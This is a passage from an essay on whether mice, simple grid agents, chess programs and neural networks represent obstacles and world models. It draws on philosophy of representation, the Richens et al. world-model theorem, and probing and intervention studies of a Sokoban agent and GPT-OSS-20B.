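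Still, a mouse could have such a map but update it slowly, or have an accurate one but not use it when it flees. Running to where the obstacle's edge used to be is consistent with both possibilities, and also with a memory of only the edge. The experiments are therefore good evidence that mice store a place as a subgoal, but they do not settle what else that memory represents.

### Mice that find a direct route

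Other experiments suggest that mice know more about space than a list of subgoals would contain. Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, trained mice to find food in one of 100 holes on a circular floor, always starting from the same entrance. They then trained the mice to find food in a second hole. In a final trial without food, the mice took a direct path they had never practised from the second site to the first. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of a cognitive map.

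The shortcut requires distances and directions. Suppose the first site is 70 cm ahead of the entrance and 30 cm to the left, and the second is 40 cm ahead and 20 cm to the right. From these two stored locations, a mouse at the second site can work out that the first is 30 cm further ahead and 50 cm to the left. The subgoal agent could take this shortcut too, because it can steer towards any coordinates it has stored. The floor had no walls to get around, so the result shows that mice can relate places to each other but is little evidence of whether they represent obstacles.

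In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, Igata, Sasaki and Ikegaya (2016) studied 14 mice in a maze with seven routes to food. The mice learned the shortest route, then learned detours as the researchers added one barrier and then another. Once both barriers were gone, all 14 mice went back to the shortest route.

After the barrier was removed, the mice had 20 trials a day and needed 9.3 days on average to settle on the shortest route again, compared with 7.5 days to learn it in the first place. Ten of them never took it on the first day. Once they did switch back, they switched faster than they had first learned the route, which suggests that they had kept some memory of it. Part of the delay could be ignorance, because a mouse that stays on its detour may not find out that the barrier has gone. Ignorance can't explain the behavior of the mice on the platform, as they had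 all crossed the space where the wall had been.

Mice can also learn quickly which routes are blocked, even when they have to flee. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* describes an arena where the direct path to the shelter was a dead end and two side paths were open. After about 10 minutes of exploration, 12 mice took a side path in 82% of their escapes. When the direct path was open, another eight mice used it 60% of the time. Mice could do this by learning a value for each path, so it does not require a map either.

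The best evidence for an explicit map comes from a preprint by Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*. They built mazes from a 6 × 6 grid of towers joined by removable walkways. On each trial, a light marked a new, randomly chosen tower as the goal. The shortest path often required the mouse to move away from the goal first.

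At junctions where the shortest path and the straight-line direction disagreed, the mice chose the shortest path more often than chance. On their third and fourth layouts, they chose it well above chance from the first day. A grid of 36 towers has 36 × 35 = 1,260 combinations of start and goal, far too many to practise one by one in a day. A mouse with a separate set of subgoals for each trip could not have learned so fast, although one that reused the same few subgoals for many trips might have come closer to that speed.

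These mice had trained on several layouts for weeks, while those on the platform had spent 20 minutes with one wall. Mice may rely on a stored subgoal when a single obstacle has stayed in place, and may learn more about connections when goals and layouts keep changing. None of these experiments compared the same mice under both conditions.

### Looking for subgoals in the brain

A mouse that remembers only the edge may run the same way as one that also remembers the wall, but brain recordings could help distinguish them. Shamash and colleagues say that how the brain stores subgoals remains unknown. They stimulated the premotor cortex with a laser only to stop the mice, so their experiments do not show that the memory is stored there. Cashin-Garbutt reported in 2021 that the team was using subgoal behaviour to study how two other areas, the hippocampus and the superior colliculus, encode goals.

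Neuroscience News' *Brain Maps of Reward Adapt Fast to New Experiences* describes imaging of the hippocampus in mice exploring a virtual environment. The mice had a stable map of space and a separate map of rewards that changed within moments when a reward moved. This makes it less likely that the hippocampus is too slow to register a change, but moving a reward is different from removing a wall. A more direct test would be to record neural activity in mice before and after the wall disappears, and look for activity that tracks the wall's old position separately from activity that tracks its edge.

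## How a hierarchy can carry information it has no symbol for

Suppose recordings from a mouse's brain showed activity that tracks the edge of the missing wall but none that tracks the wall itself. An observer might still say the mouse thinks the wall is there, because this would predict its detour. People describe computer programs the same way, and philosophers disagree about what makes such descriptions true when the program stores nothing that matches them.

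### A chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tells of a chess program designer who said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful because an opponent can usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program means "I should get my queen out early". Dennett's point is that such a description can be useful and predictive without a matching symbol inside the program.

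Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees, but asks how such descriptions relate to what the program does represent. He first sets aside the easy case, in which a program might apply a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece and so create the goal "deploy the queen". The designer's remark would then describe an ordinary goal, which exists while the program runs even if nobody wrote it into the program's text. Cummins is interested in programs that bring the queen out early without ever creating such a goal.

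If we assume that each agent knows where the wall is, we can predict the first trip in the two rooms equally well for all three. The same assumption fails to predict what the subgoal agent does when the trip is reversed. Successful prediction on one task is therefore weak evidence about what an agent has inside it, and we need to look at how the agent produces the detour.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

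*Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains and defends Dennett's distinction between three styles of representation. An *explicit* representation is a physical item that the system can use and that has content under some scheme of interpretation. The map agent's marks are explicit, and so are the row and column that the subgoal agent stores.

Dennett uses *implicit* more narrowly than most writers: a system implicitly represents only what follows logically from its explicit representations. In Spitzer's example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. In the same way, the map agent implicitly represents that its shortest route takes 8 moves, even before it searches its grid.

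A *tacit* representation is built into the way a system works. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up a rule for it. Its circuits make it add correctly, but it explicitly represents only the question, the answer and some interim results.

The subgoal agent does not represent the wall implicitly in Dennett's sense. Its two targets imply that the goal is one row up and three columns to the right of the doorway, but they don't imply that any cell is solid. If the agent represents the wall at all, it must do so tacitly.

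Cummins prefers the word *inexplicit* for information that a system has without a symbol for it, and he allows that such information can be false. He finds it in the order of a program's steps, in the fit between a program and its surroundings, and in the instructions the program carries out.

### Information in the order of steps

Cummins imagines a program that finds faults in electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Whenever it is checking a capacitor, it therefore has the information that the power supply works, without needing to record this in memory.

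A chess program could bring its queen out early for a similar reason. Suppose it considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others, and that its scoring rewards aggressive moves, which suits the middle of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program keeps rejecting moves by its other pieces and turning to the queen. By then it in effect treats a queen move as the only acceptable option, although it has no goal of moving the queen early.

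The subgoal agent switches its target to the goal only when it reaches the doorway. So while it is heading for the goal, it has the information that it has been at the doorway's coordinates, even though it keeps no record of the visit.

The agent has only compared its position with a stored row and column, whereas the fault-finding program actually tested the power supply. It is therefore doubtful that the agent also has the information that the wall is behind it. If someone moved the wall to the fifth column and put its opening in the bottom row, the agent would still reach its first target and switch to the goal, but it would then get stuck against the wall. Since Cummins allows inexplicit information to be false, he could say that the agent had the false information that its way was clear.

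### Information that depends on the terrain

Cummins's next example is a set of directions to his house that uses only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. The directions do not state where he lives. If he also gave you directions to Paul's house, you would have to follow both sets, on the ground or on a detailed map, to tell whether he and Paul lived in the same place, even if you knew your starting point. Still, the directions to his house carry information about where he lives, because if they took you to the bus depot, you could fairly complain that he had given you the wrong information.

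The chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early could also depend on its surroundings, here its opponents' moves. Suppose its opening tactics are meant to control the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the program's knights. The queen then comes out early in game after game, though none of the program's tactics concern the queen. Cummins remarks that bringing it out is really the opponent's goal.

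The subgoal agent's memory is more informative than Cummins's directions, because it gives the exact row and column of the first target. But it doesn't specify what the target is for. The same two targets would get the agent across if the wall stood in the second or third column, as long as the doorway was still in the middle row. We have to look at the rooms or watch the agent cross them to find out which wall it is avoiding. Part of the information about the wall is therefore in the rooms rather than in the agent.

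Information of this kind is easily lost when the surroundings change. Cummins imagines directions that use parked cars as landmarks, which usually work because the neighbours are usually home by the time you set out. If a car is missing one evening, you might end up in the wrong place, such as the deli.

### Rules that an agent follows without storing them

To explain the third kind of inexplicit information, Cummins compares two ways of diagnosing a broken appliance. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged, and works out from this that it makes sense to check the plug. An expert has the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". Cummins argues that the two people know different things, not the same thing in two forms. The expert knows what to do, while the novice knows a fact and has to work out what to do. This is why the novice is slower and makes different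 mistakes.

Like the novice, the map agent stores which cells are wall and works out that it should go through the doorway, while the subgoal agent, like the expert, stores where to go first. On Cummins's account, the subgoal is an instruction for one trip, not a compressed version of the map agent's knowledge of the wall, so it doesn't help the agent on the way back.

An agent might not even store the subgoal. A programmer could write "head for row 2, column 4, then for the goal" into the agent's instructions, so the agent would never read a target from memory. Cummins would say such an agent executes the rule without representing it. He compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled but does not represent a rule about stretching.

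He makes the same point about a chess program with the instruction to deploy its queen early. The program represents the positions of the pieces and can reason from them. It has no representation of the instruction, so it cannot reason about it or test it against evidence. The programmer may well have believed that the queen should come out early, but the program does not believe it. A copy of the program on the computer's disk doesn't change this, because only the software that runs the chess program reads that copy.

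Cummins concludes that inexplicit information is real and helps to explain what a system does, but that the system neither represents nor believes it. To know or believe something, a system must contain a representation that it can use as a premise in reasoning and that is open to evidence.

The subgoal agent has no such representation of the wall. Once the wall is gone, the agent can step through the cell where the top of the wall was and still go down to the middle row, on that trip and every later one. The mice also kept their detour after walking through the gap. By Cummins's standard, this is a reason to doubt that the mice believed the wall was still there, but it is a weak one because most of them made so few escapes.

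### States that guarantee facts

*Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) describes *situated automata* theory, which defines a machine's knowledge by the relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment. This account is more generous than the view the paper describes as prevailing, on which a machine knows a fact only if its state encodes a sentence stating that fact or other sentences from which the fact follows.

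Suppose a machine is in state *v*, and let W(v) be the set of all the situations in which it could be in that state. The machine's knowledge of a proposition *p* is then defined by

K(v, p) if and only if p is true in every situation in W(v).

Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, point out that a definition of this kind can satisfy S5, a standard logic of knowledge, even if the machine stores no sentences. It is easy to see why:

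- Whatever the machine knows is true, because the actual situation is one of those in W(v).
- If the machine knows *p* and knows that *p* implies *q*, then *q* is also true throughout W(v), so the machine knows *q*.
- The machine knows whether it knows *p*, because it is in state *v* in every situation in W(v), and what it knows depends only on its state.

An engineer can write down in symbols what a machine should keep track of, then compile that description into a circuit that contains no symbols. Rosenschein and Kaelbling analyse machines down to their individual logic gates and present Rex, a programming language for building machines whose informational properties an engineer can prove.

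According to the theory, the subgoal agent knows about the wall. Suppose again that the doorway could be in any of the three rows and that the agent always learns which. The agent then stores "row 2" only if the doorway is in the middle row, and in that case the bottom cell of the fourth column is wall. An agent that stores "row 2" therefore knows that the bottom cell is wall, even though it has no entry for that cell.

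But the agent gets this knowledge too easily, because it depends on which situations we count as possible. If we add a situation where someone removes the wall after the agent has learned its subgoal, the agent could store "row 2" with or without a wall in front of it. It would then no longer know that the bottom cell is wall, even though we had changed only our list of possible situations, not the agent or the rooms.

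Facts that hold in every situation on the list require even less of a machine. If all the situations include a wall somewhere in the fourth column, then every machine carries that information in every state, even when it is switched off. The worn floor in a doorway would also carry information about where the doorway was, provided that people always wore the floor down most there.

The definition also rules out false knowledge. If the map agent's grid might be out of date, the agent's state no longer guarantees where the wall is, but the theory does not count the grid as wrong. Situated automata theory therefore defines precisely how a subgoal can carry information about a wall, but it does not distinguish a representation of the wall from anything else that reliably correlates with the wall.

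### Is a disposition a representation?

Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, argues that cognitive scientists should give up the idea of tacit representation. As he describes it, the idea links what a system is disposed to do with information it supposedly represents "inexplicitly". It has become especially popular with researchers who study neural networks, where what a network has learned is spread across its connections and disposes it to settle into certain patterns of activity. Ramsey objects that all sorts of physical structures give things dispositions, and nobody thinks they are all representations.

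For example, someone could cut a groove in the floor of the two rooms, running from the start through the doorway to the goal. A marble rolling along the groove would take the same route as the subgoal agent. The groove would also count as tuned, because its maker would have cut it elsewhere if the doorway had been elsewhere. If the groove does not represent the wall, it is hard to see why a disposition to go round the wall should be enough for an agent to represent it.

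One reply is that Ramsey relies on too simple an idea of what makes a representation explicit. A computer can scatter a symbol across its memory, and it is still that symbol because of how the processor reads it. This differs from how we usually picture an explicit representation, as something like a word on a page, with its meaning there for anyone to see.

The map agent's 21 marks could be stored as a single number, with one binary digit for each cell and a 1 for each piece of wall. If we count along the rows from the top left, the wall cells are the 4th and the 18th, so the number is 2³ + 2¹⁷ = 131,080. This number looks nothing like a wall. It represents one only because the agent, when it searches, matches each digit to a cell and avoids the cells marked 1, which is itself a disposition.

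This reply shows that a structure can represent something partly because of the dispositions it gives a system, but not that every structure behind a disposition is a representation. The map agent's number has a separate digit for each cell, and changing one digit changes how the agent treats that cell on every trip. The subgoal agent has no part that could be changed to make it treat the bottom cell as open without changing anything else.

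Spitzer defends tacit representation more directly, using two conditions from the philosopher Fred Dretske. He held that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because that is not smoke's function. A state can acquire such a function through natural selection, learning or design.

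Spitzer argues that tacit representations can meet both conditions. A swimmer who learns a flip-turn gains information about how to do one, and the swimmer's "circuitry" carries that information. A calculator's circuits similarly carry information about how to do arithmetic, and engineers designed them to.

The condition about function answers part of Ramsey's objection. A stone is disposed to roll downhill, but rolling is not its function, so the stone does not tacitly represent how to roll. The groove and rubber bands are harder to exclude, because people designed the groove to guide marbles through the doorway and rubber bands to stretch. Spitzer could reply that their function is to do these things, not to carry information about how to do them. But then one could say that the function of a calculator's circuits is to add, not to carry information about how to add.

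Her argument also relies on an everyday sense of "information", which includes information about how to do something. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the subgoal agent tacitly represents how to get from one room to the other. An agent can know how to get across without representing that there is a wall in the way, just as the expert can check the plug without having any belief about why appliances fail to start.

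### How far an agent can go without representations

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought robots could do without most of this. His robots, which he called "creatures", had several layers of control, each connecting what the robot sensed to what it did. They had no central representation of the world, and Brooks credited this design with their success in real surroundings, where earlier robots had struggled.

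Some animals seem to work in a similar way. Spitzer discusses the philosopher Andy Clark's account of how a female cricket finds a mate. Her body is built to transmit sounds at the frequency of her own species' song, and each burst of song makes her turn and move towards it. Because the male repeats his song, she can keep correcting her course without building a model of her surroundings or planning a route. Clark says she has nothing worth calling an internal representation, while Spitzer says her body tacitly represents how to find a mate.

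In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) thinks that the argument over the word "representation" misses the main issue. The wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that often vary with features of the world, such as edges. If that counts as representation, the robots have representations. Kirsh therefore asks how much an agent can do without *concepts*, which let it recognise what different things have in common and reason about them when they are out of sight. He takes Brooks to claim that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts.

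Kirsh accepts that agents can do a lot by responding to what they sense. His example is a jigsaw puzzle, where you can see whether a piece fits as soon as you try it, and one correct piece never gets in the way of another. But this works only if the surroundings provide enough cues and contain no traps or dead ends that the agent has to foresee.

The sensing agent crosses the original two rooms because the wall itself provides the cues. In the layout below, the doorway is in the top row, and the bottom cell of the fourth column is a dead end.

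```
.  .  .  D  .  .  .
.  .  .  #  .  .  .
S  .  .  .  #  .  G
```

The sensing agent moves right three times, enters the dead end and gets stuck, because it would have to move away from the goal to get out. One cell earlier, it could sense only that the next cell was open, so it could not detect the trap. A subgoal agent can avoid the dead end if it stores two targets, the third cell of the top row and then the doorway. It reaches the goal in 10 moves, the fewest possible, although it has no entry that marks the bottom cell as a trap.

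According to Kirsh, when an agent's next move depends on more than it can sense, the agent must either be "pre-tuned to the future" or be able to do things like recall memories, reason about what might happen or ask for advice. Subgoals set by evolution or a designer are a form of pre-tuning. Learned subgoals are a form of memory, and Kirsh includes "useful sub-goals" among the things an effective creature will remember. The subgoal agent therefore needs more than Brooks's approach allows, but it doesn't need a description of the obstacles.

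Kirsh's example of taking advice also shows what a subgoal agent cannot do. Advice often comes from someone who sees the situation from a different point of view. We could tell the agent to head for a different cell, and it could store the new coordinates. But if we told it that someone had knocked a hole in the top of the wall, it would have nowhere to store this information. Someone else would have to work out what the hole meant for its route and give it a new target.

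Another is recovering from failure. Kirsh argues that an agent with only if-then rules cannot respond flexibly when a rule fails, because it does not know why the rule worked. A radio repairer who has tried all the standard fixes can still reason about the cause of the fault. In the original two rooms, suppose someone bricks up the doorway and opens the bottom cell of the wall instead. The subgoal agent stops in front of the old doorway, one diagonal step from the new one, and has nothing else to try. The map agent can correct two marks on its map, search again and reach the goal in 10 moves.

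## How much of the environment can be read out of an agent

An observer who reads the subgoal agent's memory finds the coordinates of the doorway and the goal. These are enough to predict the agent's trip but give little information about the rooms. Six cells of the bottom row lie outside the wall's column. None of the nine shortest routes enters that row, so each of the six could be open or blocked without changing the trip. These choices give 2⁶ = 64 layouts with the same subgoal and the same 8-move trip.

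If the 64 layouts are equally likely, the observer starts with 6 bits of uncertainty about these cells, and reading the subgoal removes none of it. The subgoal has a sensitivity of 1 to the doorway's row but 0 to the rest of the bottom row. Watching the agent cross doesn't help either, because it shows only that the nine cells on its route are open. To learn more, the observer has to give the agent other goals.

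### Six questions about the bottom row

Suppose an agent starts in the top left cell and can pursue any goal that an observer describes in terms of cells and moves. To find out whether the bottom left cell is open, the observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. The agent can move right first and later step down from the middle left cell to the bottom left cell, or it can move down first and later try the same step but stay in the middle left cell.

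Only one of these is possible in any given layout. The agent has to commit to one with its first move, when the bottom left cell is still two steps away and it can't yet sense whether the cell is open. If the agent reliably succeeds at such goals, an observer can tell from its first move whether the cell is open. With six such goals, one for each cell, the observer can identify which of the 64 layouts the agent is in.

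The map agent could find the right first moves on its grid if a programmer extended its search to cover such goals. The sensing agent would have to guess, and the subgoal agent has no entry for any of the six.

### What a capable agent gives away

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result that also covers actions that sometimes fail. Its environments have a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) never change. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. Its *goal-conditioned policy* is deterministic and chooses the next action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far.

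The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. An observer can combine these into a sequence, or offer several sequences as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. These subgoals are part of the task the observer sets, and the agent need not store any of them.

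The agent doesn't have to be perfect. The theorem assumes a *regret bound*, which limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal ψ up to depth n,

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent achieves ψ).

For instance, if δ = 0.2 and the best possible robot would succeed 90% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Under these conditions, an observer who knows only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

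|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimates improve as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals. Even an agent that often fails yields accurate probabilities if it can handle deep enough goals. In the two rooms, every move either always works or never does, so p is 0 or 1 and the error is zero. The proof requires the agent to do well on only a small set of goals, not on every goal up to depth n.

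### A door that opens seven times in ten

Suppose someone fits a stiff door to the doorway, and a push from the left opens it with probability 0.7. The observer wants to infer this probability from the agent. The agent can again meet the goal in two ways, each with ten pushes at the door. If it starts by moving right, the door must open at most r times, and if it starts by moving down, the door must open more than r times.

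The agent can't affect how often the door opens, so it does best to pick the more likely alternative.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Down |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Down |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Right |

An optimal agent switches from down to right at r = 7. The observer can see this from the agent's first move for each value of r, without waiting for any pushes. The switch comes at the median number of openings, which is close to the average of 10 × 0.7 = 7.

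Richens and colleagues turn the switching point into an estimate in two slightly different ways. To prove the error bound, they divide the switching point by the number of attempts, which gives 7/10 = 0.7. Their published algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point before dividing, which gives 0.65. The first estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because an optimal agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

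A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, with one subgoal for the opening move and two for each push. At that depth, the theorem allows an error of up to about 0.14 for this door. With 1,000 pushes, it allows up to about 0.014.

An imperfect agent may switch at a different point. With δ = 0.2, it still has to switch at 7, because at r = 6 and r = 7 the worse alternative has less than 80% of the better one's chance. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving estimates from 0.6 to 0.8. The probability of a rare event is harder to recover, even from an optimal agent. If the door opened once in a hundred pushes, the ten-push goals would give an estimate of zero.

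The method does not work on agents that look only one step ahead. If the goal is to be in the doorway after the next move, an agent standing in front of the door pushes it, whether it opens seven times in ten or once in ten. The agent's choice shows which action is best but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot use such choices to put any limits on a transition probability, even if the agent is optimal, because all the actions might have the same chance of reaching the target, and then any choice is optimal whatever that chance is. The ten-push goal works because the agent has to compare the door's chance of opening with a threshold that the observer can vary.

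### Agents that guess or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that randomise. Such an agent could choose its first move by tossing a coin, whatever the value of r. This would give it at least half the best possible chance of success but reveal nothing about the door, so the paper requires δ to be below ½. The observer looks for the value of r at which the agent's more probable first move changes. For the door and ten pushes, the error bound rises from about 0.14 to 0.32, even with δ = 0.

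The paper also covers agents that can't always tell which state they are in. The result still holds if all the cells look the same to the agent. Only the first move requires knowledge. After that, the agent can wander at random, because it will eventually reach the door and push it as often as the goal requires. It may achieve the goal without knowing it has done so.

This works because the observer states the goals in terms of real cells and sets no time limit. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent could do well without knowing the underlying world. The paper adds that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized. These conditions limit the result, since agents usually have to act on what they can observe and finish in reasonable time.

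The paper shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. The observer can ask the agent to choose between several openings in a row and a single failure. The door opens three times in a row with probability 0.7³ = 0.34 and four times with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, while a single push fails with probability 0.3. An optimal agent therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72, using goals of at most four pushes.

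### One goal or many

The theorem doesn't apply to the subgoal agent because the agent's hierarchy serves only one trip. If a third room were added, the agent would store a second doorway, but the observer would still learn about little more than one route. How much the observer can learn depends on how many different multi-step goals the agent can handle, not on how many subgoals it stores for one of them. If an agent does well on all these goals, any difference between two layouts that affects success at one of them must also affect the agent's behavior.

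The same reasoning applies loosely to animals. An observer can learn more about a maze from mice that can find their way between many pairs of towers than about a platform from mice that flee to a single shelter.

But even if an observer can recover the whole environment, the agent may not use that information. Suppose a programmer works out the best first move for each value of r and stores the answers in a table, with "down" for 0 to 6 and "right" for 7 to 10. An agent that looks up its moves in this table gives the observer the same estimate as one that calculates them. Yet no entry in the table stands for the door's probability. Like Cummins's directions to his house, the table holds some information only implicitly, and an observer has to infer the probability from where the entries change.

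Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say they have proved that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The term "world model" can obscure this difference. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term ambiguous, since people use it for learned simulators and video generators and could even apply it to policies. In that broad sense, the table agent has a world model, although it has no explicit map.

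The theorem gives the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. Richens and colleagues show that if an observer instead assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong. For example, if a map agent's grid still included a wall that someone had removed, the recovered model would include the wall too. This version cannot show that an agent has a model, because it assumes that the agent has one.

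### Agents that fall short

Real agents rarely do well on every goal. Vafa and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network gave valid taxi directions even though the street map implied by its outputs was incoherent. Each set of directions only has to work for its own trip, so the directions can all be valid without fitting a single map. This doesn't contradict the later theorem, because giving valid directions is a much weaker achievement than near-optimal performance on a wide range of deep goals.

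In 2025, Richens and colleagues tested how much of an environment an observer can recover from agents that fail some goals. They used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained ten agents at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Agents at every amount failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The researchers then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

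For agents that had learned from 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.034 with goals up to depth 50. For agents that had learned from 500 steps, it was 0.171 and 0.157 at the same depths, and goals of depth 600 only reduced it to 0.155. Deeper goals therefore help an observer recover only what the agent has learned.

The results suggest that the method can recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from an agent that fails at some tasks. But all these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model an agent already has, not that agents without an explicit model acquire one. To find out whether they do, researchers have looked inside trained networks.

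### Reading plans in a Sokoban player

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some feature from a network's internal activity. A probe can pick up information that the network does not use, as can the decoders that neuroscientists use on brain activity. Researchers therefore also need *interventions*, in which they change the activity and see how the network behaves.

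*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* combines the two methods. The agent plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board, where it must push four boxes onto four targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. It learned from 250 million moves without an explicit model of the game. Its network has three layers, each an 8 × 8 grid like the board, and passes activity through them three times before each move.

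For each square, the researchers trained one kind of probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible outputs were the four directions and "never". The researchers chose these labels in advance, which limits what the probes could find.

The simplest probes had 160 parameters and took as input only the activity at the position matching the square. They did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so they were probably not computing the agent's moves themselves. Adding the activity around each square helped very little, which suggests that the network keeps its information about each square in the matching position.

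Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend these routes from both ends, and sometimes switched from a route that would not work to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the probes predicted its later moves better, which suggests that it was improving its plan while it waited. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra time to think.

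For the interventions, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table compares how often the agent then solved the level by the long route with how often it did so when the researchers added random patterns of similar strength.

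| Layer changed | Agent's route, learned pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, learned pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns often worked too, though their results varied widely, so some of the effect may come from simply disrupting the short route. But the learned patterns worked much more often in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent uses the plans the probes detect.

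The "never" pattern made the agent go around open squares as if they were blocked. But the pattern corresponds to the agent not entering a square again, rather than to anything in the square. So an inner state can affect a route as a mark for a wall would, without representing a wall. The subgoal agent's stored doorway does this in much the same way.

The paper also gives examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, and suggests that the agent adapts using these same plans. This is weaker evidence about obstacles than it seems, because the agent sees the whole board before every move and can respond to a new wall without having stored the old layout. The mice that ran to the edge of the wall in the dark could not rely on sight.

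Richens and colleagues object to using interventions to prove that an agent has a world model, because researchers who expect the agent to adapt correctly when they change its inner picture of the world are in effect already assuming that it has a causal model. This objection matters less for the claim that the agent uses its plans, which only required showing that changing a plan changes the route in the expected way.

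### A language model's blurred map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for both a map and a plan in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it navigated square grids. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 cells and ranged from open rooms to mazes. The model read the whole grid as text, reasoned about it, and chose one move at a time.

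The researchers trained probes on the network's activity just before it began to reason. Given the coordinates of a cell, each probe had to say whether the cell was open, a wall, the agent or the goal. A probe made from a small neural network got about 70% of cells right. On 11 × 11 grids it got 75.7% right, while a linear probe got only 39.1%. The activity contained the information, but in a form that took more computation to extract. A more powerful probe can do more of that computation itself, so this is weaker evidence than the simple probes provided in Sokoban.

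The probe was best at locating the goal and the agent. It correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal cells and 72% to 100% of agent cells, depending on grid size, although it often gave neighbouring cells the same label. Its top prediction was on average less than two cells from the true position, even on the largest grids. It did less well with walls, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model does not represent wall positions in detail.

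The probes read only a few positions in the text, all after the grid. A language model can look back at earlier text, so it may have used the walls directly from the grid without copying them to those positions. The probes may therefore have missed wall information that the agent used, which would make it seem to represent where it is going better than what is in the way.

The researchers then checked the model's moves against the map they had decoded and found that, on average, 82.5% were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, so the model may have made many of its mistakes because it represented the grid imprecisely. However, at every grid size, its moves fitted the real grid at least as well as the decoded map, so something besides that map must also have guided them.

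Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% by guessing. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, using activity from before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. Reasoning reduced the accuracy of the decoded map from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network's activity from the surroundings towards the next move.

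The researchers mostly failed to change the model's behaviour when they replaced some of the network's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activity in a single layer, at positions like those the probes had read, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in all the layers at once, and only in the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move. A researcher can therefore read a coarse map in one place without any sign that the model uses it there. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, researchers could also use the patterns that the probes had learned to steer the agent.

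Arghal and colleagues also gave the model a subgoal by putting a locked door in its way. In all 100 runs, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. They then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key.

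These tests measured only behaviour, so they do not show whether the network stores the key as a subgoal. The researchers suspect that it has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it can head for a key because of what it learned elsewhere, and an observer who inferred a locked door from its detour would be wrong.

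## What could make a subgoal stand for part of the world

A subgoal shaped by a real obstacle may still not represent that obstacle. Most philosophical accounts of what makes an inner state a representation combine a relation between the state and the world with a fact about how the agent uses the state or why the agent has it.

### Information that has a job

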